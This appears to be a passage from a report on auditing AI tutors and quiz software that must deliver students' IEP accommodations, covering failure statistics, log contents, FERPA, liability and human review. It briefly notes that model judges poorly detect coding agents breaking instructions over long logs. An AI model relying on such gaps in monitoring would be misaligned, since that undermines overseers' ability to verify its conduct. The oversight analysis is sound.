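A low overall failure rate can hide a student who never receives an accommodation. Suppose 200 students in a district are entitled to extra time, and each takes 60 quizzes a year. Someone mistypes one student's code, so that student gets no extra time all year. The vendor can still truthfully report that its software failed on only 60 of 12,000 quizzes, or 0.5 percent.

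Random checks might miss a fault that affects only one student. If the district samples 300 quizzes, there is about a 22 percent chance that none of them belong to that student. Checking one quiz for each of the 200 students takes less work and is certain to find the fault. Intermittent faults take more checks, and the district would need about 30 clean checks of a particular student's quizzes to rule out a failure rate of one in ten. A compliance report should therefore list the worst result for any student on any line of a plan beside the average. The school owes the accommodation to each student individually, so good results for the other 199 do not excuse a failure for one.

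### What a log should hold

A parent or investigator needs enough detail to compare the plan with what happened. These invented entries cover two of Maya's lines:

| What to record | Line 1: extra time | Line 2: one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Student and plan | Student 0412; record approved September 8, 2026 | The same |
| What brought the line into force | Quiz opened at 10:02; class limit 20 minutes | Maya asked how to add 2/3 and 1/4 |
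| What she received | A 30-minute limit; quiz stayed open until she submitted it at 10:31 | The exact text of every message on her screen |
| Her choices | Turned down a break at 10:22 | Asked for all the steps |
| Checks | Limit matched the record | Each verdict, the judge's version and the number of rejected drafts |
| Changes and faults | Who changed the limit, when and why | Any time the plan failed to load |
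| Software | Version of the quiz program | Version of the model and its instructions |

The log has to record what Maya actually received as well as how her accommodation was set, because a quiz can close early even when the time multiplier is correct. It also has to record the assistant's exact words, because asking the same question later may produce a different answer, as Mian and Obinna found with IEP generators.

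The log should also record every occasion when a line applied, even when the software did nothing. Otherwise a month without break offers looks the same as a month when Maya didn't use the software. The software should prevent anyone from changing an old entry without leaving a trace.

Separate entries make the log easier to audit. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on 200 records of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as those about reading files, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions across a long log. An investigator who asks a model to read a term of Maya's conversations and report any breaches could get a poor answer for the same reason.

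### What privacy law allows

FERPA gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records within 45 days of asking. These include records that a company keeps for the school, but may not include every file about the child. At least one federal court has held that staff emails about a student were not education records unless the school had put them in the student's file. A contract should therefore state that the logs are education records and that parents can see them.

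Maya's parents may see only what concerns her. If a teacher planned work for Maya and Owen in one conversation, the school has to be able to separate the two students' information before showing the conversation to either family. FERPA lets the school share records with a vendor without parents' consent if the vendor does work that school staff would otherwise do, stays under the school's direct control in handling the records, and uses them only for that work. State investigators can generally see the records when enforcing federal requirements.

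It is harder to decide how long to keep the logs. A parent normally has one year to file a state complaint under IDEA and two years to ask for a hearing, so a log that a vendor deletes each summer could be gone before anyone needs it. But federal rules for online services forbid companies from indefinitely keeping personal information collected from children under 13, and Maya is twelve. A sensible compromise is to keep the accommodation entries and the assistant's messages for at least two years, and to restrict access more tightly for what Maya typed, because her remarks about a bad morning at home are rarely needed to show whether the assistant gave her one step at a time.

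### Who answers when the assistant fails

A school that buys software keeps its duty under IDEA. The Section 504 regulations forbid discrimination "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", which fairly clearly covers a vendor's product. But a lapse breaks IDEA only if it is material.

A contract can set whether the school district or the vendor pays when an accommodation fails. The district could require the vendor to name the accommodations it supports, provide test results for each one, give the school its logs, report faults promptly, give notice before changing the model and cover the cost of making up lost services. Without such terms, the district might have to compensate a family and have no way to recover the money from the vendor.

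Official guidance says little about assistants that fail to follow a plan. In July 2025 the US Education Department told districts that they could spend federal grants on AI, including tutoring, if they complied with existing law, and that educators should lead its use. The department set no standard for how often an assistant must deliver an accommodation. Ohio's strategy concentrates on staff who write and manage plans. *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?* (Arundel, 2026) reports that a guide published in July 2026 by CADRE, the special education dispute centre, is for parents who use AI in disagreements with schools. Some educators wonder whether AI is helping more families to complain, though Arundel reports that the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

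No published decision appears to hold a school liable because an AI assistant failed to deliver an accommodation. The violation in *William A.* was the inadequate IEP, not the use of AI tools.

*Wilkes v. Canyons*, a May 2026 decision by a federal court in Utah, is even less relevant. Zirkel describes it in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026). The parents of a boy with autism challenged several years of his schooling, including a period when the district had replaced his IEP with a Section 504 plan. They relied on court cases that AI had invented to argue that they could bring claims from more than two years back. The court rejected the argument and ordered their attorney to pay the district $7,000. Holding the person who used the tool responsible fits the general pattern, but lawyers have their own duty to check what they file. The case doesn't settle what a school owes a student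 when a tutor or quiz timer fails.

### How much a human reviewer adds

Schools may try to meet their duty by having a person check the assistant's work. Kruthof's results suggest that people can be much better at this than model judges. People can also agree closely, as when three people labelled a shared sample of the MCJudgeBench answers and had an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But those raters had a list of constraints and considered each one separately. The studies also treated people's labels as the truth, so they can't show how often careful people are wrong.

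A teacher checking an AI's messages during a lesson may miss a broken rule while looking for good teaching, as one apparently did in the UK trial of LearnLM. The workload would also be a problem. If 18 students with IEPs each received 40 messages in a 50-minute lesson, the teacher would have to approve one about every four seconds.

People also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If the loop worked as well as SEQUOR's figures suggest, a reviewer would read about 1,100 released answers for each violation found. Reading the answers that the judge rejects is a better use of time, since about half would contain a violation. Reviewers should also read a small random sample of released answers for every student, because violations that the judge misses won't be among the rejected answers.

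The design of the review matters too. Mian and Obinna suggested that IEP generators could produce outlines instead of finished prose, so that a qualified person has to think about each suggestion and expand it. A review screen for line 2 could similarly show the question "How many actions does this message ask for?" instead of an "approve" button.

A school can test how well its reviewers spot violations by mixing in messages that it knows break the plan. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted violations and finds three real ones, the number of real violations in that sample is probably closer to five, provided that the planted ones are as hard to spot as the real ones.
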